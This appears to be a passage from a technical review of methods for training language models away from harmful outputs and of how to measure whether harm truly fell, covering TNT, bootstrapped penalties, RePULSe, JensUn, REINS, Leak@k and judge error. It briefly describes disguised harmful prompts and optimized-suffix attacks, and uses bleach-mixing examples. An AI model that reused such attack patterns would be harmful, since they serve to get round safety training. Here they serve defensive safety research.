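TNT's first step is identical to an unlikelihood step if training minimizes KL(target‖model). Under that objective, the logit of each token j changes by η(t_j - p_j), where t_j is the target probability and p_j the current one. At the start, t_j is 0 for the marked token and p_j/(1 - p) for every other token, where p is the marked token's probability. The marked logit therefore falls by ηp and the others rise by ηp_j × p/(1 - p), as they do under the unlikelihood loss -log(1 - p).

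The two methods differ once an unmarked token has gained too much. In the bathroom example, one step of gradient ascent against harmful answer B raised harmful answer A to 0.826 and lowered the refusal to 0.143. The rescaled target is 0.761 for A and 0.217 for the refusal. From that point, TNT would lower A's logit by 0.065η and raise the refusal's by 0.074η, whereas gradient ascent and unlikelihood would keep raising A most. (This comparison follows from the softmax gradient, not from the paper.)

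Zhang and colleagues also tested KL(model‖target), which pushes harder against a marked token that is already rare. They gave marked tokens a target probability of about one in a million, because a target of zero would make the divergence infinite. When a marked token has a probability of 0.01, the push on its logit is about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for KL(target‖model). This probably explains why versions that used KL(target‖model) throughout changed the model least but could remove only part of the unwanted behaviour.

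The main experiments used T5, a model with 220 million parameters. In one task, the model summarized news articles, and a program marked names and other entities that did not appear in the article. In the other, it replied to online comments, and a classifier marked toxic words. The table compares methods at settings that removed at least three quarters of the unwanted behaviour. Similarity measures word overlap with the original model's outputs, from 0 to 100.

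| Task and training | Outputs with the fault | Similarity | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: none | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries: negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Summaries: unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries: TNT | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies: none | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Replies: negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
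| Replies: unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies: TNT | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Negative likelihood increased the number of repeated words about 17-fold in the summaries and 18-fold in the replies. (The paper's text gives 38-fold for the replies, but the counts it reports imply 18-fold.) Unlikelihood repeated words less often but put question marks in the middle of sentences. Both comparison methods also trained on the unmarked tokens in the ordinary way, and without this they produced only broken text after a few steps.

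TNT's advantage was clear for the replies. For the summaries, it matched the unlikelihood loss in similarity and removed slightly fewer faults, so its benefit at this level was mainly cleaner text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, TNT preserved more of the original summaries than the rival losses did when removing up to half of the invented details. Beyond that point, the rival losses preserved more, but their outputs had many more obvious errors.

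Deleting bad examples from the data was less effective than any of these methods. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the T5 summarizer on articles whose summaries contained no invented details, 13.6% of its outputs still had invented details, and similarity was only 48.0.

TNT requires annotations on individual tokens, and the developer must keep the original model in memory and run it at every training step. The finished model takes no extra compute to run. The annotated answers should come from the model itself, because training on labelled comments from the original dataset made every method less precise.

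#### Where the old probabilities are a bad target

TNT can't improve on the original model's ranking of the unmarked outputs. Suppose that after "Mix bleach with", the model gives "ammonia" a probability of 0.6, "vinegar" 0.3 and "water" 0.1. If a reviewer marks only "ammonia", TNT's target gives "vinegar" 0.75 and "water" 0.25. A model that matched this target perfectly would suggest vinegar, which is also dangerous to mix with bleach, three times in four.

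The target can also block useful generalization. Pushing down "ammonia" might lower "vinegar" too, if the network represents the two pieces of advice similarly. Gradient ascent would leave "vinegar" lowered, but TNT would push it back up to 0.75, because TNT treats everything unmarked as behaviour to preserve. Zhang and colleagues warn that unmarked bad words similar to the marked ones may become more common. Marking "vinegar" as well, or starting the mark at an earlier word, fixes this.

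Reinforcement learning can reach almost the same target without token marks. If training maximizes a reward minus β times KL(new‖old), the best possible distribution is proportional to

old(x) × exp(reward(x)/β).

With a reward of 0 for acceptable answers and -1 for unwanted ones, a β of 0.1 multiplies each unwanted answer's weight by e^-10, or about 0.00005, and keeps the acceptable answers in their original proportions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is nearly equivalent to the rescaled distribution. A developer whose detector judges whole answers can therefore aim for that distribution too, though the same limit applies to harmful answers that the detector misses.

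### Penalizing the likely alternatives too

If the model's most likely alternatives are rephrasings of the unwanted answer, the developer can penalize them too. Li and colleagues do this with two methods, which they call bootstrapping because the extra negatives come from the model's own predictions.

The token version, BS-T, spreads the penalty over several tokens at each position. Let e be a list with 1 for the listed token and 0 for all others, and let q be the model's current distribution over its k most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Training minimizes

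Σ t_v log p_v, where t = (1 - λ)e + λq,

and treats t as fixed during each step. With λ = 0, this is gradient ascent. Otherwise, the logit of token v changes by η(p_v - t_v), which splits into two parts. One is gradient ascent on the listed token at a strength of 1 - λ. The other changes each logit by -ηλ(q_v - p_v), which lowers the most likely tokens and raises the rest, and so flattens the distribution.

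Whether flattening helps depends on which answer is most likely. The next table applies BS-T to the bathroom example with λ = 0.5, k = 1 and η = 1, treating each of the four answers as a single token, and compares it with the gradient ascent part of BS-T alone. The second row swaps the probabilities of the refusal and harmful answer A. The developer penalizes B in both rows, and all the figures are calculated rather than measured.

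| Most likely answer | Total harm before | Gradient ascent part alone | BS-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A, at 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.774 |
| Refusal, at 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.211 | 0.253 |

BS-T prevents the rise in harm when A is the most likely answer. But if the refusal is the most likely answer, the squeezing effect would have helped, and BS-T cancels part of that benefit.

The choice of k also matters. With k = 2 in the first case, the two most likely answers hold 90% of the probability, so q barely differs from p and harm rises to 0.808. If k equaled the vocabulary size, the flattening part would disappear and BS-T would be only a weaker form of gradient ascent.

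The sequence version, BS-S, generates N likely answers to each prompt and adds them to the list:

loss = (1 - λ) × loss on the listed answers + λ × loss on the generated answers.

The developer can generate the answers once before training or replace them at intervals. BS-S works with any of the usual penalties, including NPO and BS-T.

The developer has to generate these answers at a low temperature, which makes likely outputs even more frequent. If the answers were sampled from the current model at its ordinary settings and all received the same gradient ascent penalty, the penalties' effects would cancel on average, because each output would lose probability when it was sampled and regain it when others were sampled.

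The table gives results on TOFU for a model with 8 billion parameters. The score combines forgetting with general ability, and higher is better. All the methods except retraining used a retain set.

| Method | 10% of authors removed | 5% removed | 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the removed authors | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
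| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

BS-S beat NPO on all three tasks, though only by 0.01 when removing 10% of the authors. When removing 1%, every method fell far short of retraining. The log-probabilities that Li and colleagues tracked during training are more direct evidence about how probability was redistributed. Under both new methods, the listed answers and the likely alternatives declined together, whereas under NPO the alternatives became more likely.

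On WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, BS-S lowered accuracy to 26% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. NPO had reached 27% and 30%, so the difference in forgetting was small. The main benefit was that the model kept more of its general knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU was 58% before training, and fell to 54% after BS-S and 52% after BS-T, compared with 44% after NPO. RMU, an older method that alters the model's internal representations, did about as well as BS-S, with 29% in biology, 27% in cybersecurity and 55% on MMLU.

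Unlike a TOFU question, a dangerous prompt can have a safe answer that the model is likely to generate, and unfiltered BS-S would penalize that answer along with the harmful ones. A developer should therefore use a detector to check the generated answers and penalize only those that are harmful.

### Searching for rare harmful outputs

On-policy training slows down as it succeeds, because the model produces fewer harmful answers to penalize. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it, but a chatbot with millions of users would still give it regularly.

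Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe, which trains another language model to find the rare outputs. The search aims for a distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(-β × reward(x)),

where p is the current model and a reward model scores each output x. The exponential makes low-reward outputs more frequent, while the factor p favours those that the current model might actually produce.

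For example, suppose one output has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of -5, and all others have a reward of 2. The bad output makes up about 10% of the new distribution when β = 1 and 99% when β = 2.

At each training step, the developer draws samples from the search model and weights them to correct for the difference between that model and the intended distribution. The developer then updates the main model with a gradient ascent step on these samples and an ordinary reinforcement learning step on the main model's own samples. The search model is also trained to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible, since finding one kind repeatedly would leave the others unaddressed.

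The search should help because it increases the fraction of harmful probability that each sample removes, as a calculation with separate logits shows. Let h be the total probability of harmful outputs, assumed to be small. Let C be the sum of the squared shares that individual outputs have of h, and S the sum of the squared probabilities of the safe outputs. If the developer samples from the current model and penalizes harmful outputs, each sample reduces h by an average fraction of about ηh(C + S). With a perfect search, every sample is harmful and harmful outputs still appear in the model's proportions. The fraction is then about η(C + S), which doesn't shrink with h. With h = 0.001, C = S = 0.25 and η = 0.1, each sample removes an average of about 0.005% of the remaining harmful probability without the search and 5% with a perfect search.

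The simplest experiment by Zhao and colleagues matches this prediction. They trained a small model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of listed bad words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then reduced it little further. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

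They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, and counted an output as bad if its reward was below a fixed threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, though for the smaller model this held only when that rate was low. A version that sampled from the main model instead of the search model did worse, so the search contributed to the gain. RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to attacks that append a string of optimized tokens to a prompt, but this test used only ten prompts.

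RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computation per step as the other methods, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates. This comparison was fair because the models had almost stopped improving. When they loosened the KL penalty and training took longer to converge, RePULSe fell far behind methods that had twice as many updates.

The same reward model guided the training and judged the results, so the experiments can't detect harmful outputs that it scores too highly. The method also applies gradient ascent to outputs that are already rare, which is when squeezing is worst. The ordinary reinforcement learning step and its KL penalty probably limit the damage, but a developer could also replace gradient ascent with a penalty that fades. The search model also needs protection, because its purpose is to produce bad outputs and a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

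### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

The gate in *Gradient-Gated DPO* is a cheaper way to limit squeezing. It multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

g = σ(50 × (s - 0.1)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)),

where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is almost 1 at s = 0.3, exactly 0.5 at s = 0.1, and 0.08 at s = 0.05. It never closes completely, because g is still 0.007 when s is zero. Another version uses the probability below which the least likely tenth of the tokens fall. With its default settings, that version never reduces the term by more than 56%.

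Gating stopped the fall in the preferred answers' probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But Cal-DPO, an existing method that trains the difference between answers towards a fixed value, achieved much of the same benefit without a gate. In the 410-million-parameter model, Cal-DPO raised the log-probability of preferred answers by 1.03 and lowered that of unrelated answers by 3.02. With the gate added, the increase was 1.51 and the decrease was 1.04.

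The paper also used two language models to compare the outputs of gated and ungated training on 30 prompts. The gated versions won between 52% and 69% of the comparisons. This is encouraging, but 30 prompts is a small sample, and the paper leaves the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

A developer with only negative signals could use g as a weight on gradient ascent. This would avoid NPO's tendency to stop too early on long answers, because a geometric mean doesn't depend on length. In the earlier example, where every token of a hundred-token answer had fallen to 0.53, the gate would still be fully open.

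However, the gate would lose part of its benefit in negative-only training, because there is no push towards a preferred answer for it to prolong. It would only limit how much probability moves to the wrong outputs. The gate needs no extra model, but its threshold may need tuning for each model and dataset. In one run that began with a different kind of initial training and used a lower threshold, the gate barely took effect, and the preferred answers still became much less likely.

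### Supplying a replacement answer

When every likely alternative is unacceptable, the developer has to supply an acceptable one. JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, trains the model to output "No idea" instead, repeated or cut to match the length of the unwanted answer. A second loss keeps the model's distribution on a retain set close to that of the original model.

The usual way to train towards a fixed phrase is to minimize its negative log-likelihood, which here equals the KL divergence from the phrase to the model. JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

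JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2. If the replacement token has a probability of q, the total push on the logits, adding up the absolute values, is 2(1 - q) with the KL divergence and

q(1 - q) log((1 + q)/q)

with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table evaluates both formulas.

| Probability of the replacement token | Push with KL | Push with Jensen-Shannon |
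|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A model that can answer a question is unlikely to begin with "No idea", so q is small at first and the KL push is near its maximum. The retain loss has no gradient yet, because the model still matches the original, so nothing opposes the large early changes. Singh and colleagues found that these changes lowered the quality of the model's ordinary answers, and further training did not restore it. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two losses stayed about equally strong, and quality remained stable.

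They report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with JensUn answered none of the removed questions correctly, even under their strict test with many wordings. Its ordinary answers also stayed closer in quality to the original model's than those of models trained with the other methods. With many unlearning methods, later training on unrelated material brings the removed facts back, but this training restored little of what JensUn had removed. JensUn also held up when the model's parameters were stored at lower numerical precision, which can expose facts that training had only hidden.

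The choice of phrase matters more for harmful behaviour than for facts. "No idea" is an acceptable answer to a question about a private person's address. It is a safe but useless answer to a question about cleaning a bathroom, and a model might learn to give it to every question about cleaning. The retain set should therefore include harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. If one type of prompt should get a real answer and another a refusal, they need different replacements.

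### Suppressing harm and encouraging refusal separately

Methods that involve no training also need a destination for the freed probability. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert this activity into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Some features are active when a model gives harmful instructions, and others when it refuses.

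REINS combines two interventions:

- **Harm-Inhibit** lets the model begin its answer and calculates how much each feature supports those opening words. It then generates the answer again with the most supportive features set to zero throughout.
- **Refusal-Enhance** uses a fixed set of features that are more active during refusals than during either ordinary answers or harmful ones. It raises these features over the first part of the answer.

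The refusal features come from 16 calibration examples, which combine four instructions with four written refusals. These refusals are examples of wanted behaviour, so REINS doesn't rely on negative signals alone.

Ding and colleagues separate encouraging refusal from suppressing harmful answers because a feature that supports a harmful answer need not be the opposite of one that supports a refusal. Encouraging refusal may be too weak if the model still strongly favors the harmful continuation, and suppressing that continuation may produce degraded text instead of a coherent refusal. When they judge an intervention, they therefore distinguish safe refusals from collapse, since both reduce harmful replies.

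Tests of REINS used two base models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and 900 harmful prompts disguised as ordinary tasks. One prompt asked how to hide the source of a large cash donation, under the guise of seeking advice on crowdfunding a film. Some earlier steering methods left the harmful answers largely intact, while others reduced them because the model's output collapsed. REINS greatly reduced harmful answers and increased safe refusals. It also outperformed the earlier methods on three existing sets of harmful prompts.

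Ding and colleagues revised the disguised prompts until the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to about 90% of them, which made the prompts especially hard for that model. So that rate doesn't indicate how often the model would fail on ordinary requests, and the results on the existing sets are better evidence that the method generalizes.

REINS can be switched off or adjusted without retraining, but it requires sparse autoencoders for the model and an extra pass to select features for each prompt. It also steers towards refusal whenever it is active, so Ding and colleagues add a gate that applies it only to prompts the gate classifies as high-risk. This leaves answers to other prompts almost unaffected, but the result then depends on the gate's classification.

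### Adding new penalties round by round

A developer can also respond to each new fault with another penalty. In theory TNT suits this approach, because the order of removal doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues recommend reapplying it as new problems appear.

How quickly this works depends on how the harmful probability is divided among answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and each round removes the most common remaining harmful answer and rescales the other answers' probabilities in exact proportion. The table shows the share of harmful answers in two cases. In the concentrated case, the harmful answers have probabilities of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. In the scattered case, 500 harmful answers each have a probability of 0.001.

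| Rounds | Concentrated harm | Scattered harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 49.95% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 49.5% |

A few rounds solve most of the problem in the concentrated case, but in the scattered case new faults would keep appearing for hundreds of rounds unless each penalty also affected similar answers. Long answers are usually scattered, since the same advice can take countless forms. The developer should therefore mark the dangerous words and look for common types of fault, as well as listing complete answers.

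In real training, an update against a new fault can revive an old one, so the developer should keep the earlier negative examples in the training set and test for the old faults after every round. Penalties can also create faults, such as the repeated words and stray question marks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Penalizing repeated words would not remove the cause, so if such faults keep appearing, it makes more sense to change the loss or supply a target output.

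### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on what the developer has besides the negative signals.

| What the developer has | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives only | A fading or gated penalty, with a stopping rule for each output | Leaves the destination open |
| Marked tokens and a reference model | TNT | Keeps the old ranking of unmarked outputs |
| A good detector | On-policy training with a KL penalty, or RePULSe once harm is rare | Can make missed harm more likely |
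| An agreed replacement answer | JensUn with a retain set | May give the same reply to harmless questions |

Few developers are limited to the first row. Anyone who can train a model can save a copy before training, and using that copy as a reference model requires memory and computation but no new data. Marked tokens are harder to obtain, though a reviewer who objects to an answer has usually noticed which words are the problem.

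Before training, the developer can preview the best result that the reference model allows by sampling its answers to the problem prompts, discarding the ones that the reviewers or the detector would mark, and having people read the rest. If 150 of 500 answers are marked and readers judge 90 of the other 350 to be harmful, even perfect rescaling of whole answers would leave about 26% harmful. If that is too high, the developer needs a better detector or more complete marks. If the remaining answers are harmless but mostly refusals or nonsense, better detection won't help, and the developer needs examples of good answers.

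## Measuring whether harm fell or moved

A count of the marked outputs can't show whether training removed harm or only moved it. For that, a developer has to compare everything the model produced before training with everything it produces afterwards, in five steps:

1. Before training, define outcome categories that cover every possible response.
2. Collect test prompts, including some that are unrelated to the target.
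3. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model and the trained model, at the same settings.
4. Sort the responses with a judge, usually another language model, and check the judge against human labels.
5. Compare the shares of all the categories, with confidence intervals.

### Categories and prompts

Six categories of output are enough for most purposes: the targeted harm, the same harm in other words, other harm, refusals, safe and useful answers, and nonsense. The developer should define them before seeing the new outputs, because afterwards it is tempting to classify a vague rephrasing as harmless. The definitions should also cover mixed answers, so that an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions counts as harmful.

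*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from an explained refusal to full compliance. Every answer at level 3 (a partial answer with heavy caveats) or above counts as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was willing to help, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted. A developer who is mainly worried about injuries might choose a different threshold, as long as it is the same for both models.

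Refusals and nonsense both lower the share of harmful outputs, so they need separate categories. When Ding and colleagues suppressed harmful features without also encouraging refusal, many outputs were neither harmful nor explicit refusals. A small classifier can help find the nonsense. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses one that sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text.

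The test prompts should include rewordings of the prompts that caused trouble. Singh and colleagues tested unlearned models more strictly by using 15 rewordings of each question, with and without unrelated questions and answers in front. This stricter test also raised the original model's measured accuracy, by 31%. The original and trained models therefore need to be tested on the same rewordings, or the training will look worse than it was.

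Prompts about other hazards can reveal effects like those Mushtaq and colleagues found, where training on one topic changed refusals on several others. The tests also need to include ordinary tasks, and a standard benchmark may not be enough. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trains a second model to rewrite prompts until the unlearned model answers a valid question badly, which exposes losses that fixed benchmarks miss. The developer should report results for each group of prompts separately, so that a gain on one doesn't hide a loss on another.

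### A worked example

Suppose a developer samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts, before and after training. The next table gives invented counts for this example, and its third column of numbers shows what plain rescaling would produce, rounded to whole responses. The targeted share fell from 20% to 1%, so rescaling multiplies every other category's count by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

| Outcome | Before | After | Rescaling | After minus rescaling |
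|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted harm | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rephrased harm | 100 | 180 | 124 | +56 |
| Other harm | 50 | 90 | 62 | +28 |
| Refusal | 550 | 560 | 681 | -121 |
| Useful safe answer | 80 | 70 | 99 | -29 |
| Nonsense | 20 | 90 | 25 | +65 |
| Total harm | 350 | 280 | 196 | +84 |

The targeted harm fell by 95%, but total harm fell by only 20%. Rescaling, which removes the target and keeps the other outputs in the same proportions, would have cut total harm by 44%. The trained model gave 84 more harmful responses and 121 fewer refusals than rescaling predicts, so the update also changed the proportions of the other outputs. Nonsense rose from 2% to 9%, which a count of harmful outputs would not show.

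This comparison assumes that the targeted harm was spread evenly over the prompts. Suppose instead that all 200 targeted and all 100 rephrased responses came from the same 40 prompts, split equally among them. Those prompts produced 400 responses, of which 200 were not targeted. Rescaling within each prompt would multiply the untargeted responses by 390/200 and predict 195 rephrased ones, more than the 180 observed. The developer should therefore calculate the prediction for each prompt and add up the results, which requires more than ten samples per prompt. Results from a method that rescales single tokens, such as TNT, can also differ from this prediction even when the method works perfectly.

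### Confidence intervals

If all the responses were independent, the standard error of a share s among n responses would be √(s(1 - s)/n). That is 1.5 percentage points for the old harmful share of 35% and 1.4 for the new share of 28%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval for the 7-point fall is 2.9 to 11.1 points. The interval for the fall from 80 to 70 useful answers includes zero, so that fall might be chance.

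Ten responses to the same prompt contain less information than ten independent responses, because a prompt that draws one harmful response will probably draw others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Rewordings of one request cause the same problem, so they should count as a single group.

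The remedy is to calculate the change in the harmful share for each prompt and treat the 100 changes as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √100 is the standard error. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval for the fall in harm runs from 1.1 to 12.9 points. With 40 points, it runs from -0.8 to 14.8, so the developer couldn't claim that harm fell. Both models answer the same prompts, so this method also removes variation from some prompts being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, because they add precision without requiring more data.

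Relative changes, such as the 20% fall, and the gap between the result and rescaling have no such simple formula. The developer can use the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the old and new responses to each drawn prompt, and recalculate the quantity of interest.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

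Taking more samples per prompt reduces the error only up to a point. In an example from Miller where the prompts range evenly from easy to hard, taking four samples per prompt instead of one halves the variance, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more prompts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge's errors can be larger than the sampling error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears. If both are known, the true harmful share is

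(flagged share + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1).

Suppose the harmful shares of 35% and 28% in the example came from a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 35.3% and 27.1%, so the fall looks slightly larger. But training has replaced much of the blatant harm with rephrasings, which may be harder to recognise. If the judge catches only 70% of the new model's harmful responses, the corrected new share is 35.4%, which means training has not reduced the share of harmful responses.

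A developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors on each model separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's correction for another can favour the wrong model with apparent confidence. In a test on biology questions with the same judge, the denominator of the correction formula was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A small denominator also magnifies every error in the estimates, and Fiedler advises treating all results from such a judge with caution.

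The human labels should come from a random sample of each model's responses, including those that the judge cleared, because harm that the judge missed would otherwise go uncounted. The labels also add uncertainty. For example, a sensitivity of 70% estimated from 100 harmful responses has an interval of about 9 points each way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds intervals that include both this uncertainty and that of the test responses. Including it in the bootstrap means redrawing the labelled responses too. The formula handles only two categories, harmful and harmless, so correcting all six would take a table of how often the judge puts responses from each category into each of the others.

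High agreement with human labels in someone else's validation study doesn't show that a safety judge will be accurate on the outputs of the model being trained. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to adversarial prompts. The judges' accuracy varied with the type of attack, the model that wrote the responses and the category of harm, and on average it was only slightly better than chance. Another judge had already flagged the labelled responses, so they were harder to judge than a random sample, but a model trained to avoid listed harmful outputs may produce similarly difficult cases.

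### Why one answer per prompt misleads

Many evaluations use greedy decoding and record one answer per prompt. The result is reproducible, but it shows only the most likely token at each step. Suppose an answer's first word determines whether it is harmful, and training lowers the probability of the harmful word from 51% to 49%. The greedy answer changes from harmful to safe, but users who receive sampled answers get harmful ones almost as often as before.

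Judging each prompt by a single sampled answer is also unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that this misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten for deployment decisions. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because the test then measures a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

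Measuring rare outputs takes far more samples. If a harmful output has a probability of 1%, a developer who draws 100 samples has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of never seeing it. When n samples contain no harmful output, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. An upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence, is a better measure. A hundred clean samples are therefore compatible with a harmful share of up to 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean samples.

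Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this concern into a measure for unlearning. A scoring method rates each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the removed information it reveals. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k sampled responses. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one response leaks. In that case, the estimate uses the Pass@k formula with leaks in place of right answers, so a high value is bad. For example, two leaks in 200 samples give an estimate of 1% at k = 1 and 54% at k = 64.

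Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt from models unlearned with NPO and its variants, RMU, or GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. They used TOFU, WMDP and MUSE-News, a set of news articles. The table gives some of their TOFU results for a 1-billion-parameter model, in percent. A response counts as a leak if an automatic classifier labels it as implying the correct answer. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are later unlearning methods.

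| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 |
| Retrained without the removed authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

Leakage rose steeply with k for every method in the table, including from 23% to 94% for NPO on MUSE-News. Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, mattered more than temperature. When top-p excluded most of the unlikely tokens, leakage on TOFU barely grew.

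In the last row of the table, a model that never saw the removed authors still "leaks" in 62% of cases at k = 128, presumably because it guesses correctly or the classifier makes mistakes. This makes Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to forget less certain. NPO's lead over this baseline grows from 4 points at k = 1 to 12 at k = 128, so repeated sampling does reveal leakage that a single answer misses. BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay below the baseline at every k.

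Judge errors accumulate over many responses, as leaks do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that such false alarms account for much of the apparent success of attacks that try many variations of a prompt. When a measure depends on the worst of many responses, people should check the flagged ones.

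Leak@k can also give a good score to a model that produces nonsense. On WMDP, the NPO model's score stayed at chance for every k. When asked to answer in its own words, the model produced gibberish, which the judge scored as zero leakage.

### Why word overlap is a poor measure

Many unlearning benchmarks use ROUGE-L to compare responses with the unwanted text. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It combines the fractions of each text that this series makes up into a score from 0 to 1. Developers who want to suppress the text treat a low score as success.

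Suppose the unwanted sentence is "Mix bleach with ammonia". The table shows how three possible replacements score.

| New response | Longest shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A row of hash signs | None | 0.00 |
| "Combine ammonia and chlorine cleaner" | 1 word | 0.22 |
| "Never mix bleach with ammonia" | 4 words | 0.89 |

The nonsense scores best and the warning worst, with the dangerous rephrasing close to the nonsense, because the score measures only whether the wording changed. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives similar examples from unlearning, where false answers score high if they are worded like the original and correct answers score low if they are worded differently.

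Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 questions and found poor agreement, while a language model that saw the question and the correct answer agreed with people almost perfectly. The questions were factual, though, and factual correctness is easier to judge than harm. It also helps to ask the judge for two separate scores, as Li and colleagues do, one for how natural a response is and one for how close its meaning is to the original. Nonsense scores low on naturalness, and a rephrasing scores high on similarity.

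### What changed inside the model

Two models with the same test scores can have changed in different ways. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for such differences in the parameters. They use the squared gradient of the loss to measure how sensitive a model's predictions on a set of texts are to each parameter, and calculate how far this pattern shifts during unlearning. They do this for the targeted texts, for related texts that the model should still handle, and for general text. TRIAGE sorts each result into one of four classes:

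- A no-op barely shifts anything.
- A partially localized update shifts the targeted texts more than the related ones.
- A collateral-dominant update shifts the related texts at least as much as the targeted ones.
- A globally destructive update shifts general text by at least three quarters as much as the more affected of the other two.

The table shows five of the 12 methods, applied to an 8-billion-parameter model on WMDP. The accuracy columns give the fall relative to the original accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

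| Method and class | Accuracy fall, targeted | Accuracy fall, related | Shift, targeted | Shift, related | Shift, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, no-op | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RMU, partially localized | 48.4 | 27.9 | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive-RMU, collateral dominant | 53.9 | 49.2 | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 |
| NPO, collateral dominant | 29.4 | 16.4 | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 |
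| Gradient ascent, globally destructive | 55.1 | 57.4 | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 |

Adaptive-RMU and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the targeted questions by about the same amount, but gradient ascent also changed how the model handled general text. Further training on the removed material restored 30 points of accuracy after Adaptive-RMU and almost none after gradient ascent. Accuracy barely recovered after gradient ascent because the model had collapsed, so this result is not evidence that gradient ascent removed the knowledge more thoroughly.

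The boundaries between the classes are less certain. RMU and Adaptive-RMU fall into different classes because of differences smaller than the margins of error, and gradient ascent's shift on general text is smaller than its margin of error. Across the 12 methods, a larger shift on related texts than on targeted ones didn't predict greater loss of related abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou present TRIAGE as a supplement to behavioural tests. It could help a developer decide which models need more testing.

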